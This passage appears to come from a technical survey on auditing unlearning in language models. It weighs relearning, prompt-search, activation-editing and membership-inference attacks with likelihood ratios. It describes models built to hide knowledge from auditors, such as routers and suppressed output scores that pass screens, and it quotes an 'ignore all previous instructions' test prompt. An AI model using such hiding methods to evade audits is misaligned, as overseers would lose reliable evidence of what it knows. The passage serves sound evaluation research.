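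Fast recovery doesn't prove that a model retained the knowledge either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a theoretical example of a model that never had access to a dataset but still recovers the relevant ability after one training step. A researcher who labelled models by how quickly they recover would wrongly conclude that this one had the knowledge. The example doesn't show how common such cases are in real language models. To avoid this error, researchers can compare each model with a reference model given the same training.

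### Planting the knowledge

The cleanest way to avoid this circularity is to plant the knowledge. A researcher teaches a model some invented facts, hides them, and then runs the attack. In Kaleem's suppressed models, for example, the frozen lower layers guarantee that the facts are still there. The researcher can label the knowledge as present based on how the model was built, so no attack has to succeed first.

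Planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find, however. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports tests on 33 models, each finetuned for one narrow purpose. Comparing their activations with those of the original models revealed what the finetuning had been about, even on unrelated text. These traces were much stronger than those left by ordinary chat training. An attack that reads activations would therefore have a higher d on planted models than on real ones. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when planting something.

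*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to measure how natural a planted model is. One is to train a classifier to tell its written reasoning from the original model's. If the planted model is perfectly natural, the classifier is right only half the time. Another is to decode the change in activations into words and count how many relate to the planted material. The count should be zero. An auditor could use these scores to choose among planted models before measuring d on them.

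Researchers can also make planted knowledge harder to recover. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that further training had recovered almost all the hidden ability of models that perform well only when given a password. It therefore trains its own models to keep hiding their ability under fine-tuning. This removes one reason planted knowledge can be unrealistically easy to recover, but the resulting d describes models with that particular protection.

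Other models hide something for reasons unrelated to research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that refuse or give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers asked two Qwen models 90 questions and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts.

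For the smaller model, ten ordinary replies per question brought out 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics, the figure was 73%. That training couldn't have taught the facts, so the model must already have known them. No technique eliminated the false answers. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation had worked well on planted secrets in earlier studies, but here it made the answers less honest than the baseline. An auditor who had measured this technique's d on models with planted secrets would have greatly overestimated it here.

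The 73% figure may understate d for the facts the Qwen models did learn, because the list of facts came from another company's model and may include some they never learned. But the researchers also preferred questions that sometimes drew a true answer over questions that the models always refused, which could make the figure too high. Censorship also differs from unlearning, so these models are a reasonable source of d only when an auditor suspects a similar kind of hiding. An auditor should probably measure d on both planted and naturally occurring examples, and report the lower figure if the two differ.

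### Models trained to resist the attack

Training a model against the attack that the auditor plans to use can lower d sharply. During unlearning, one such method, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. The TAR model was the only one on which most of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks failed.

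An auditor who doesn't know whether the developer trained the model to resist an attack can average the attack's chances of failure over both cases. Suppose that fine-tuning recovers knowledge that is still present with probability d = 0.9 in ordinary unlearned models and d = 0.1 in models trained to resist it, and that a model that still holds the knowledge has a 30% chance of being trained to resist. Fine-tuning then fails on such a model with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. With f = 0, the likelihood ratio is 2.9, compared with 10 for a model known to be ordinary, so a failure raises a 10% probability of absence to 25% rather than 53%. These inputs are invented, but they show why an auditor should ask which attacks the developer trained against.

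Resistance to one version of an attack often disappears when the attacker changes the settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, five of which had special defences, including a version of TAR. It tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most damaging one that left the model's general ability largely intact. Every model failed against at least one attack, with a harmfulness score of more than 0.74 out of 1. The paper also cites a review which found that papers proposing defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best at several hundred.

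TamperBench measured whether models still refuse harmful requests, not whether they hold hazardous knowledge. Refusal may be easier to undo, so the benchmark's results don't give a value of d for unlearning. They do suggest that failure with one configuration is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent than failure with all 40. But the auditor has to measure both d and f with the same search, because taking the best of 40 results also makes a chance success more likely.

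Developers can also train a model to relearn slowly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical material out of the training text and, at intervals during training, pushed the weights in a direction that made medical text harder to predict. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, unless the auditor knows that nobody trained the model to relearn slowly.

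### Collapsed models

An attack can also fail because unlearning has badly damaged the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy each version regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

| Effect of unlearning | Number of models | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
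|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed the model | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Lowered the hazardous score without general collapse | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Wrecked the model | 3 | 0 to 1.2 |

The attacks barely raised the accuracy of the models in the first row because those models had lost almost none of it. An auditor who defined success as a gain in accuracy would record these attacks as failures, even though the models still answer the questions openly. The threshold for success should therefore apply to the final score. Che and colleagues' models all scored close to chance before the attacks, so using a threshold on the gain made little difference in their case.

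To identify the collapsed models, Ataee and Triantafillou compare each model before and after unlearning, using hazardous text, related text that it should still know, and ordinary Wikipedia text. They estimate how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each weight, then measure how much unlearning changed the pattern of sensitivities. On Wikipedia text, the change was 11% to 15% for the three models that collapsed and at most 2.2% for the five that lost accuracy without collapsing. A model that shows a large change on ordinary text may resist the attack only because it no longer works properly.

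If a recovery of 5 percentage points counts as a success, the attack succeeded on all five functioning models that had lost accuracy. A failure on another such model would then have a likelihood ratio of 7 in favor of absence. The attack failed on all three wrecked models, which gives a ratio of only 1.25 if they still hold the knowledge, though nobody knows whether they do. An auditor who applied the ratio of 7 to a wrecked model would raise the probability of absence from 10% to 44%, when 12% would be more defensible.

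Collapse doesn't always prevent a model from relearning. One collapsed model, trained with gradient difference (the method also used for Che and colleagues' GradDiff model), could barely hold a conversation, yet fine-tuning raised its score from 25% to 67%. It still scored 52% on a general multiple-choice test, so it had evidently kept enough ability to show what it knew. The TAR model had almost the same general scores but recovered to only 36%. Poor fluency alone therefore doesn't explain TAR's resistance. Training against fine-tuning probably contributed, although comparing one pair of models can't prove it.

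A simple control is to teach the damaged model some harmless new facts, using as much training as the attack did. If it cannot learn those, its failure to recover the hazardous facts is no evidence that they are gone.

### Failed membership inference

Some audits use membership inference, which tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. The attacker usually learns a rule that separates examples the model trained on (members) from examples it didn't train on (non-members), then applies the rule to the examples the model was supposed to forget. If the rule classifies those as non-members, the auditor may conclude that unlearning worked.

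Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. Training pulls the model towards its members and does nothing with non-members, but unlearning pushes the model away from the examples it is supposed to forget. Those examples can then look different from both groups. A rule trained only on members and non-members must still put them in one group or the other, and may classify them as non-members because they no longer look like members. Sun and colleagues call this result illusory forgetting. In terms of d, they warn that an attack may reliably detect ordinary members and still miss examples whose membership unlearning has hidden.

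They support this with a mathematical bound on the attacker's error. The bound contains an extra term that grows with the mismatch between the examples used to build the rule and the examples under audit, so a larger mismatch weakens the usual guarantee. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the error itself must grow.

Their experiments used image classifiers, not language models. In the main test, they retrained the classifiers without the forgotten images, so all of those images were non-members. For one classifier, existing attacks put the share of non-members between 5% and 87%, while the better version of their own method put it at 94%. This shows that membership inference can be very unreliable, but the errors run in the opposite direction from illusory forgetting. The attacks mistook images the model had never seen for members, so these errors concern f. The argument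 about d is plausible for the reason they give, but this test doesn't confirm it.

Dorna and colleagues found some evidence in language models that membership inference is less reliable after unlearning. Their four membership measures clearly separated models trained with the target facts from models trained without them, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but their verdicts on unlearned models were unstable. Storing the weights at lower precision adds no knowledge, yet it often brought back signs of membership that unlearning had suppressed. The four measures scored only 0.48 to 0.61 out of 1 for stability under this change, compared with 0.95 for a measure based on how much of an answer the model can complete. An auditor who had tested these measures only on ordinary trained models would have ranked membership inference among the better tests and put too much weight on its failure after unlearning.

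## How often attacks fail when the knowledge is absent

Auditors estimate f, the false-recovery probability, the same way they estimate d, but on reference models instead of known-positive ones. If attacks on ten reference models produce no false recoveries, the rule of succession gives an estimate of 1/12 for f, or about 8%.

An auditor needs to know f before lowering the threshold for success. Suppose that lowering it raises d from 0.8 to 0.95. If f stays at zero, the likelihood ratio for a failure rises from 5 to 20. If f rises to 0.8 because most reference models now clear the threshold too, the ratio falls from 5 to 4, so a failure is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, even though the test is more sensitive.

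### Apparent recovery without knowledge

Models can earn points on multiple-choice tests by luck or by using shortcuts in how the questions are written. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the WMDP biology questions that have shortcuts, 43% on those without them, and 36% when it had to rate each answer separately.

Reporting the best of several runs further inflates scores that come from lucky guesses. In their relearning tests, Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly and recorded the highest score across three learning rates. A model that was guessing would start at zero on these questions and rise to about a third once training changed its guesses. Its best score would be higher still, so even a 40% threshold may count some lucky guessing as recovered knowledge.

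Scoring the wording of a reply causes a similar problem. ROUGE, one of the measures that Dorna and colleagues tested, counts the overlap between a reply and the correct answer. A model that doesn't know the fact can still match the rest of the sentence.

For probes, the floor can be far above 50%. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained linear probes to tell passages that a model had memorised from paraphrases that it hadn't, and tested them on new passages. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, they used the best accuracy over five layers. They also treated a probe that was nearly always wrong as equal to one that was nearly always right, since reversing its answers makes it accurate. When they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to find, 5% of the results still exceeded about 93%.

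Rupa and Andy also ran their method on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. They measured how much better the probe separated memorised passages from paraphrases than it separated one set of paraphrases from another. This effect was more than half as large in the random copy as in the trained model.

A prompt found by search might itself supply the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare how much information the answers require with how much a prompt can hold. Each four-choice answer takes 2 bits, so encoding the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes some 1,430 bits. A 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. This shows only that the answers would fit. The search the paper considers used fewer than ten questions, so it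 had no direct access to the other answers.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it memorised them, used seven of the questions to find a prompt that worked well on that model, and then gave the prompt to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. It had not undergone unlearning and probably knew some of the answers, so the prompt may have produced part of the gain by recovering knowledge that the model already had.

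In a separate test by Feng and colleagues, accuracy after a prompt search was 53.9% when the software compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3% when the model wrote out its answer. Requiring success in both formats would lower f and probably d.

Retraining a model on the target material can teach the model that material from scratch. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) raises this objection to attacks that retrain image classifiers on labelled examples of a forgotten category. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured how often this happens. They trained ten classifiers without one category of images, then trained each on five images from that category. Seven then recognised at least 90% of new images from the category, which gives f = 8/12, or 0.67.

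The models differed more in how fast they learned. The seven successful reference models needed 44 to 48 passes through the five images, while models unlearned with SSD needed 25 to 35 and those unlearned with POUR-D needed 15 or 16. Five of the six runs on unlearned models succeeded. If all six models still held the category, d is 6/8, and a failure has a ratio of only 1.3. Stopping every run after 40 passes would leave d unchanged but lower f to 1/12, raising the ratio to 3.7. That cut-off was chosen using these same runs, so an auditor would have to fix it in advance and check it on new models.

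Some unlearned models relearn less readily than the reference. Models treated with a third method, Amnesiac, did not recover the category in any of three runs, although most classifiers that had never seen it learned it. If the Amnesiac models still held the category, d would be 1/5 and a failure would have a ratio of 0.42, making absence less likely. In *UNO* (2025), which tests image generators, every unlearned model regained less than the retrained reference on handwritten digits and more on faces, though each figure comes from a single run.

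Dorna and colleagues control for what relearning itself teaches by dividing the reference model's gain from relearning by the unlearned model's gain. A result of 0.5 means the unlearned model gained twice as much. But they cap the result at 1, so their measure cannot show whether the unlearned model is abnormally resistant to relearning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* makes a similar criticism, that the measure does not detect when scores fall because the model has become worse at producing text.

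### Training on some facts and testing on others

A better relearning attack, like Kaleem's, never trains on the facts it tests. Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced this design for unlearned language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They randomly divide the facts a model should have lost into two sets, T and V, retrain the model on T, and test it on V. If the facts are independent, training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V. But if the model still knows the facts in V and has only learned to withhold such answers, training on T may lead it to answer questions about V again.

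They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had truly removed that date, the weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the right answer been 1949. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. High accuracy on V means that the weights still carry information about the answers, provided that nobody could work them out from T and general knowledge.

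Making the questions independent of each other takes a lot of work. WMDP contains near-duplicates, including two versions of one question about the software of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger cut its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785, mostly by discarding any that looked similar. They also used twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated school and professional subjects, and invented birthdays. In each test, they retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. On every set of facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

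The invented birthdays allowed a direct check on f. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of them, and its highest score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. That is within the normal range for guessing on 157 questions, especially for the best result they could get, but a threshold of 30% would have counted this result as a success. They didn't run the same check on the real facts, for which a model without the knowledge is much harder to find.

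Retraining failed to recover most of the birthdays after two of the three unlearning methods, with recovery rates below 35%. The recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy divided by the original model's, so if the original model scores near 100%, these rates are close to the 25% or so expected from random guessing.

In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining had brought the facts back, but some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and most of the recovery disappeared. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a blog post about the paper, Roger took the corrected result as a sign that unlearning had removed the birthdays, but warned that facts added by finetuning may be unusually easy to remove.

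In the discussion under that post, a reader suggested that the test might be too harsh. Removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap that reflects the missing knowledge, so a little retraining would let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that he would not trust such a gap to keep the information from an attacker. If a reference model would relearn more slowly, the gap is a trace of the knowledge, and the knowledge counts as present.

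The design can lower d, because if a model hides each fact separately, training it on T may not help recover the facts in V. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by training a model to withhold some birthdays and not others, but retraining still raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one constructed model.

Others have since adopted the design, with some changes:

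- *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) retrains on 80% of the facts for 100 passes, which would be hard to justify if the tested facts were among them. Its biology set has 144 questions, so a single split leaves about 29 for testing, and a guesser's score on 29 questions can easily be 16 points above or below 25%.
- *RepSelect* (2026) splits the facts in half, leaving 95 biology questions for the test. It measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which can reveal changes too small to affect which option ranks first.
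- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses accuracy on the held-out facts as its measure of recovered knowledge, because the gain from retraining is hard to compare between models that start at different levels.
- *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrains a model on two topics and tests it on three others. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000.

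*Unlearning That Lasts* concludes that the attack recovers little beyond what the attacker supplied. That may be right, but nine correct answers could be either lucky guesses in a familiar style or remnants of real knowledge. Giving a reference model the same 1,000 steps would help tell which.

### One screen tested on both kinds of model

Most studies measure how a test performs either on models with the knowledge or on models without it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured both for the same test and added two models that hide what they know. They started from nine language models in five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They taught each model four invented facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept, then repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten to produce a reference model. They used five random seeds, giving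 45 combinations of model and seed, which they call cells.

Their screen looks for signs that the model is still familiar with the facts to be forgotten. For each fact, it measures the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text) on wordings that never appeared in training, then subtracts the loss of the base model, which never learned any of the facts. It does the same for 16 similar facts that no model has learned. If the changes in loss for the four target facts rank significantly below those for the 16 others, the model is more familiar with the target facts than it should be and fails the screen. Otherwise it passes, which counts as a failed attempt to find the knowledge.

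The number of comparison facts matters more than it may seem. With m target facts and n comparison facts, the smallest p-value the ranking can produce is

1 / C(m + n, m),

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, that is 1/70, or 0.014. Yang and Yeung were screening up to 20 candidate models in each cell and correcting for the number of comparisons, so they needed a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The screen could not have failed any model, however much it knew, and all 820 of their unlearned candidates passed. This was a blind attack, and all those passes were worth nothing. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and 498 of the 820 failed.

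They then ran the working version on models whose state they knew, using wordings they had set aside for this test. One disguised model was a router that sent any question mentioning a forgotten subject to the base model and everything else to the model with the facts. The other kept the facts but had a fixed penalty on its output scores for the forgotten answers. Adding one to each count of passes, as the rule of succession does, gives these ratios.

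| Model that holds the facts | Cells in which it passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Absence after a pass, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts planted, not hidden | 0 of 45 | 45/1 = 45 | 83% |
| Router | 10 of 45 | 45/11 = 4.1 | 31% |
| Suppressed output scores | 28 of 45 | 45/29 = 1.6 | 15% |

The numerator is 45 each time because the reference model passed in 44 cells. The same pass is strong evidence against facts left in plain view, moderate evidence against a router and very little evidence against suppressed scores. An auditor who quotes a ratio for the screen therefore has to say which way of hiding it applies to.

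These differences come from how the screen works. It checks only for facts that are too familiar, so lowering the scores of the right answers helps a model pass. The screen often detects the router because of an unintended mismatch in its losses. Its losses on the target facts are exactly the base model's, while its losses on the comparison facts come from the other model, which drifted during training. A router whose other model drifted less might pass more often.

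Yang and Yeung also use a fuller set of tests, including one for whether a model's losses are close to the reference's. The model with suppressed scores passed all of them in 12 of the 45 cells. Even if the reference had passed them all in every cell, the ratio would be only 46/13, or about 3.5.

The ratio of 45 is probably too high, because the cells are not independent. Five seeds of the same model tend to behave alike, and most of the undetected suppressed models came from just two families. Zero passes in 45 independent trials would put the true pass rate below 6.4% with 95% confidence, but zero in nine would only put it below 28.3%. Counting each of the nine starting models once gives a ratio of 10, if the reference passed for all nine. Counting each family once gives a ratio of 6. From a 10% prior, those ratios give posteriors of 53% and 40%, compared with 83% for a ratio of 45.

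### Retraining noise

A reference model is one of many that the same training could have produced. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times in one cell from each family and compared the losses on individual facts. For nine facts in ten, the gap between two retrained models was at most 0.93 nats in the median family, and this limit ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families. Losses in nats use the natural logarithm, so a gap of 0.93 means that one model gives the right answer about 2.5 times the probability the other does, and a gap of 2.92 means about 19 times.

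A test that demands a closer match than this will detect "knowledge" in models that have none. Yang and Yeung tried a stricter certificate, which required a model to pass the screen, keep its loss on the retained facts below 0.5 nats, and return almost exactly to its original behaviour after relearning the forgotten facts. Their reference model met all three conditions in only 1 cell of 45. Treating every failure as a sign of leftover knowledge would give f = 45/47, or 96%. In most cells, the models had never learned the retained facts well enough to get below 0.5 nats, so the failures had little to do with forgetting.

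Passing the one-sided screen does not show that a model matches the reference model, which never learned the facts. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were statistically equivalent to the reference, with a tolerance of 0.93 nats.

Yong and colleagues account for retraining noise by comparing each unlearned classifier with the range spanned by ten retrained ones. When they checked the range on another retrained model, it showed no sign of leftover knowledge on five of six measures, and the result on the sixth was inconclusive. A range from ten models is still rough, but an auditor with only one retrained model for reference cannot tell a trace of knowledge from ordinary variation between training runs.

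### Facts that a model can infer

Some facts can be partly predicted from what the model is allowed to keep. Feng and colleagues tested Phi-1.5 on questions based on TOFU, a widely used benchmark about invented authors. The model was released before the benchmark existed, so it could not have known the answers. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the multiple-choice questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others, which Feng and colleagues attribute to patterns shared across the invented authors. There were ten questions per author, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the model could also have learned facts about an author in training that helped it answer the remaining questions.

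Yang and Yeung's screen does not work on TOFU. An official version of Phi-1.5 retrained without the target authors has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the facts about them (2 nats is a probability of 14%), while the comparison facts that no model has learned have a loss of about 8 (0.03%). The retrained model predicts the target facts fairly well because it has learned what such answers usually look like. All 16 unlearned candidates therefore failed the screen in each of three runs, and the retrained reference presumably would too. With f close to 1, failing the screen is not evidence for or against unlearning.

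Choosing a better threshold would require knowing how well a model without the facts can infer them, and the auditor can't learn that from the comparison facts. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem to this effect using two cases in which the auditor's measurements are identical, but in one of them the forgotten facts can be inferred from the retained data. The right threshold is lower in that case. Any rule based only on those measurements must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. The proof assumes that no candidate would be acceptable in both cases, and it doesn't cover auditors with other access, such as to the model's weights.

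An auditor can check how easily a model could infer a set of facts from supporting evidence. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence for each fact in the base model's prompt, measure its loss on the fact, and subtract the loss of the model that learned the fact directly. A large difference means that the fact is hard to infer. In 25 controlled cases, the ranking of facts by this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from a retrained reference model. If the difference is near zero, the auditor needs a real reference model or different facts.

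### Using the score itself

Reducing a score to success or failure throws information away. The likelihood ratio for an exact score is

P(score | absent) / P(score | present).

Suppose a model answers 56 of 200 four-choice questions correctly after an attack. Models without the knowledge guess, with an accuracy of 0.25, and models with it reach 0.35. If the answers are independent, the ratio is

(0.25/0.35)⁵⁶ × (0.75/0.65)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 5.8.

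The score of 56 favours absence by 5.8 to 1 and raises a 10% probability of absence to 39%. If the auditor instead used a threshold of 60 correct answers, f would be about 0.06 and d about 0.94, so every score below 60 would get the same ratio of about 16. That ratio overstates the evidence from a score of 56 and greatly understates the evidence from a score of 50, which has a ratio of 104.

The result depends heavily on the accuracy expected of models that still hold the knowledge. If they reached 0.50, a score of 56 would favour absence by about 300 million to 1. If they reached only 0.30, the ratio would be 0.76, slightly favouring presence. An auditor has to get these figures from known-positive and reference models, and needs the spread of scores in each group as well as the average. Dorna and colleagues' two groups of 30 models provide such spreads for text, and Chen and colleagues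 use the same arrangement for models that also process images.

Retraining noise widens both spreads. If the true accuracy of models of the same kind varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the ratio for 56 correct answers falls from 5.8 to about 2.7. More questions would make this model's score more precise but would not reduce the differences between models.

The possibility that the attack is blind matters even more. Suppose that it brings only 60% of the models that hold the knowledge to an accuracy of 0.35 and leaves the other 40% at chance. The probability of the score if the knowledge is present is then a weighted average of the two cases, and the ratio for 56 correct answers becomes

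1 / (0.6/5.8 + 0.4) ≈ 2.0.

| Correct answers out of 200 | Ratio if the attack works on every model with the knowledge | Ratio if it works on 60% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 104 | 2.5 |
| 56 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 59 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 1/141 | 1/85 |

High scores remain strong evidence of presence, but low scores become much weaker evidence of absence. Because 40% of the models with the knowledge score exactly like models without it, the likelihood ratio in favour of absence cannot exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 to 1. If the prior probability of absence is 10%, even a score at or below chance cannot raise it above 22%, however many questions the auditor asks.

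## Setting the prior from the record of unlearning methods

An auditor who knows nothing about a model except that it has gone through unlearning can start from how often unlearning has worked before. Suppose that researchers have tested eight methods and none achieved removal, which is one reading of Che and colleagues' results. The obvious estimate of the removal rate is 0/8, but a prior of zero would stay at zero whatever the attacks found. The rule of succession, with its uniform prior, avoids this and puts the probability that the next method achieves removal at

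(0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 1/10.

The removal rate is still quite uncertain after only eight methods, with a 5% chance that it is above 28%. The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives a method an even chance of removing the knowledge before any results are seen. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and after the same eight methods it gives an estimate of 1/18, or about 6%.

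The calculation wrongly treats the eight methods as independent trials. RMU and RMU + LAT are versions of one idea, so if one of them only hides knowledge, the other probably does too. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) distinguishes three main approaches: pushing the weights away from the forgotten text, making the outputs uninformative, and redirecting the model's internal activations. If the eight methods amount to three independent families, the prior becomes 1/5. A failed attack with a likelihood ratio of 5 then raises the probability that the knowledge is absent to 56% instead of 36%.

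*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each list four families of unlearning methods, but not the same four. Four families would give a prior of 1/6. Qian and colleagues tested six methods on three models each, and counting all 18 combinations as separate failures would give 1/20. That count is too fine, because further tests of one method are mainly evidence about that method and show little about the next one.

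*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* gives some evidence on whether different unlearning methods fail in the same way. Across 320 pairs of attack and question, the amounts leaked by four methods were only weakly correlated (−0.02 to 0.29), so the methods tended to leak different answers. But the prior depends on whether the methods fail together at removing knowledge, and all four leaked a great deal.

### The record from 2025 and 2026

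Four recent studies, including the retraining experiments of Yang and colleagues, extend the record.

| Study | Unlearning methods | Attacks | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Four versions of representation misdirection | Fine-tuning, pruning, prompt search, reading or editing activations | Biology accuracy rose from 26–30% to 63–64%, against 63.9% before unlearning |
| Qian and colleagues | Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors, PALU, attention shifting | Repeated sampling, repeating key words, lower-precision weights | The best attack on each model recovered 13–96% of hidden answers |
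| *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* | NPO, SimNPO, AltPO, RMU | Reformulated prompts | 73–84% of attempts succeeded, against 87.5% without unlearning |
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO, RMU, KLUE | Retraining | Accuracy rose from 0% to 14–76% |

Representation misdirection, the family of unlearning methods that includes RMU, pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a chosen vector, usually a random one. Dang and colleagues also tried vectors that represent truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. They then attacked each version of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on WMDP biology.

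| Vector | Before attack | Fine-tuning on five texts | Cancelling one direction | Prompt search | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 62.8% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 62.8% | 33.1% | 56.1% |
| Sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 63.8% | 26.3% | 49.9% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 62.5% | 41.4% | 47.6% |

An auditor who had only fine-tuned these models would have found two that resisted, but cancelling a single direction in the activations restored nearly all the lost accuracy in every version. Dang and colleagues found that direction by comparing the unlearned model with the original, so an auditor without the original couldn't have run this attack. The fine-tuning result for the truthfulness version is also doubtful because the training lowered that version's score on a general knowledge test from 54.9% to 47.4%, and so may have damaged the model.

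Qian and colleagues also asked for forgotten facts indirectly. For example, they asked which continent a person's country of citizenship is in, so that the model had to use the country without stating it. After unlearning with task vectors, a Llama model's accuracy fell by 64% on simple chains like this one, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Some of the remaining accuracy may be guesswork, because a continent is easier to guess than a country and the comparison was with the original model, not with one that had never learned the facts. The recovery attacks give stronger evidence. In 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model, the best attack brought back at least 35% of the answers that unlearning had hidden.

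*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reports success rates of 73% to 84%, but these are harder to trust. The researchers asked 40 questions about two invented authors, phrased in eight styles such as role play and appeals to authority. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A human checker agreed with seven of ten verdicts, and two of the three disagreements were over replies wrongly counted as leaks. In the paper's showcase example, a model could guess that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City from his name alone. Running the same attacks on a reference model never trained on these authors would show how much of the reported success is real recovery.

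Guessing also inflates Yang and colleagues' retraining scores, but their study provides separate evidence about how the methods work. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. Neurons with positive values support the answer, and those with negative values oppose it. Removing knowledge should weaken the support, but for most methods the opposition grew more than the support shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that take on this opposing role "spurious unlearning neurons". The pattern fits suppression, although a measure based on small changes can misjudge the effect of large ones.

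### Methods that resisted

The few apparent exceptions depend on the model or the attack. On Llama, the best of Qian and colleagues' attacks recovered only 13% of what PALU had hidden, but PALU also halved the model's score on a reasoning test. On two Qwen models, attacks recovered 62% and 47% of what PALU had hidden. On the larger Qwen model, two of the three attacks recovered between 0% and 4% of what attention shifting had hidden, but the third, repeated sampling, recovered 91%.

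Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU, penalises the growth of opposing neurons during unlearning. After retraining, its accuracy was 13% to 15% on Llama and 5% to 29% on Qwen, the lowest of any method in every test. Guessing would score about a third, so these scores may mean only that retraining hardly changed the model's answers. Yang and colleagues also have not reported how SSIUU performs against attacks that edit activations, which broke every version in Dang and colleagues' tests.

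*DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as if its prompt contained an instruction to withhold certain material, then tests it with a prompt that tells it to ignore all previous instructions. On 500 Harry Potter questions, this attack raised the recovery score of a model with a real instruction from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40, but raised the DUET-trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The DUET-trained model had no instruction in its prompt to ignore, so the attack would probably have failed even if the knowledge remained, and its failure is almost no evidence of removal.

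A method that nobody has broken can't simply count as a removal. Suppose that an attack broke seven of eight methods and failed on the eighth, and that it misses knowledge that is present 20% of the time. Judged by the other seven, the eighth method had a 1/9 chance of achieving removal. The failed attack multiplies the odds by 5 and raises that chance to 38%. For a ninth method, the prior is 2/10 if the eighth achieved removal and 1/10 if it didn't, so the average is

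0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14.

Counting the eighth method as a removal would have made the ninth method's prior 20%. If the attack on the eighth method had been blind, that prior would have been about 11%.

### Why the mechanism matters

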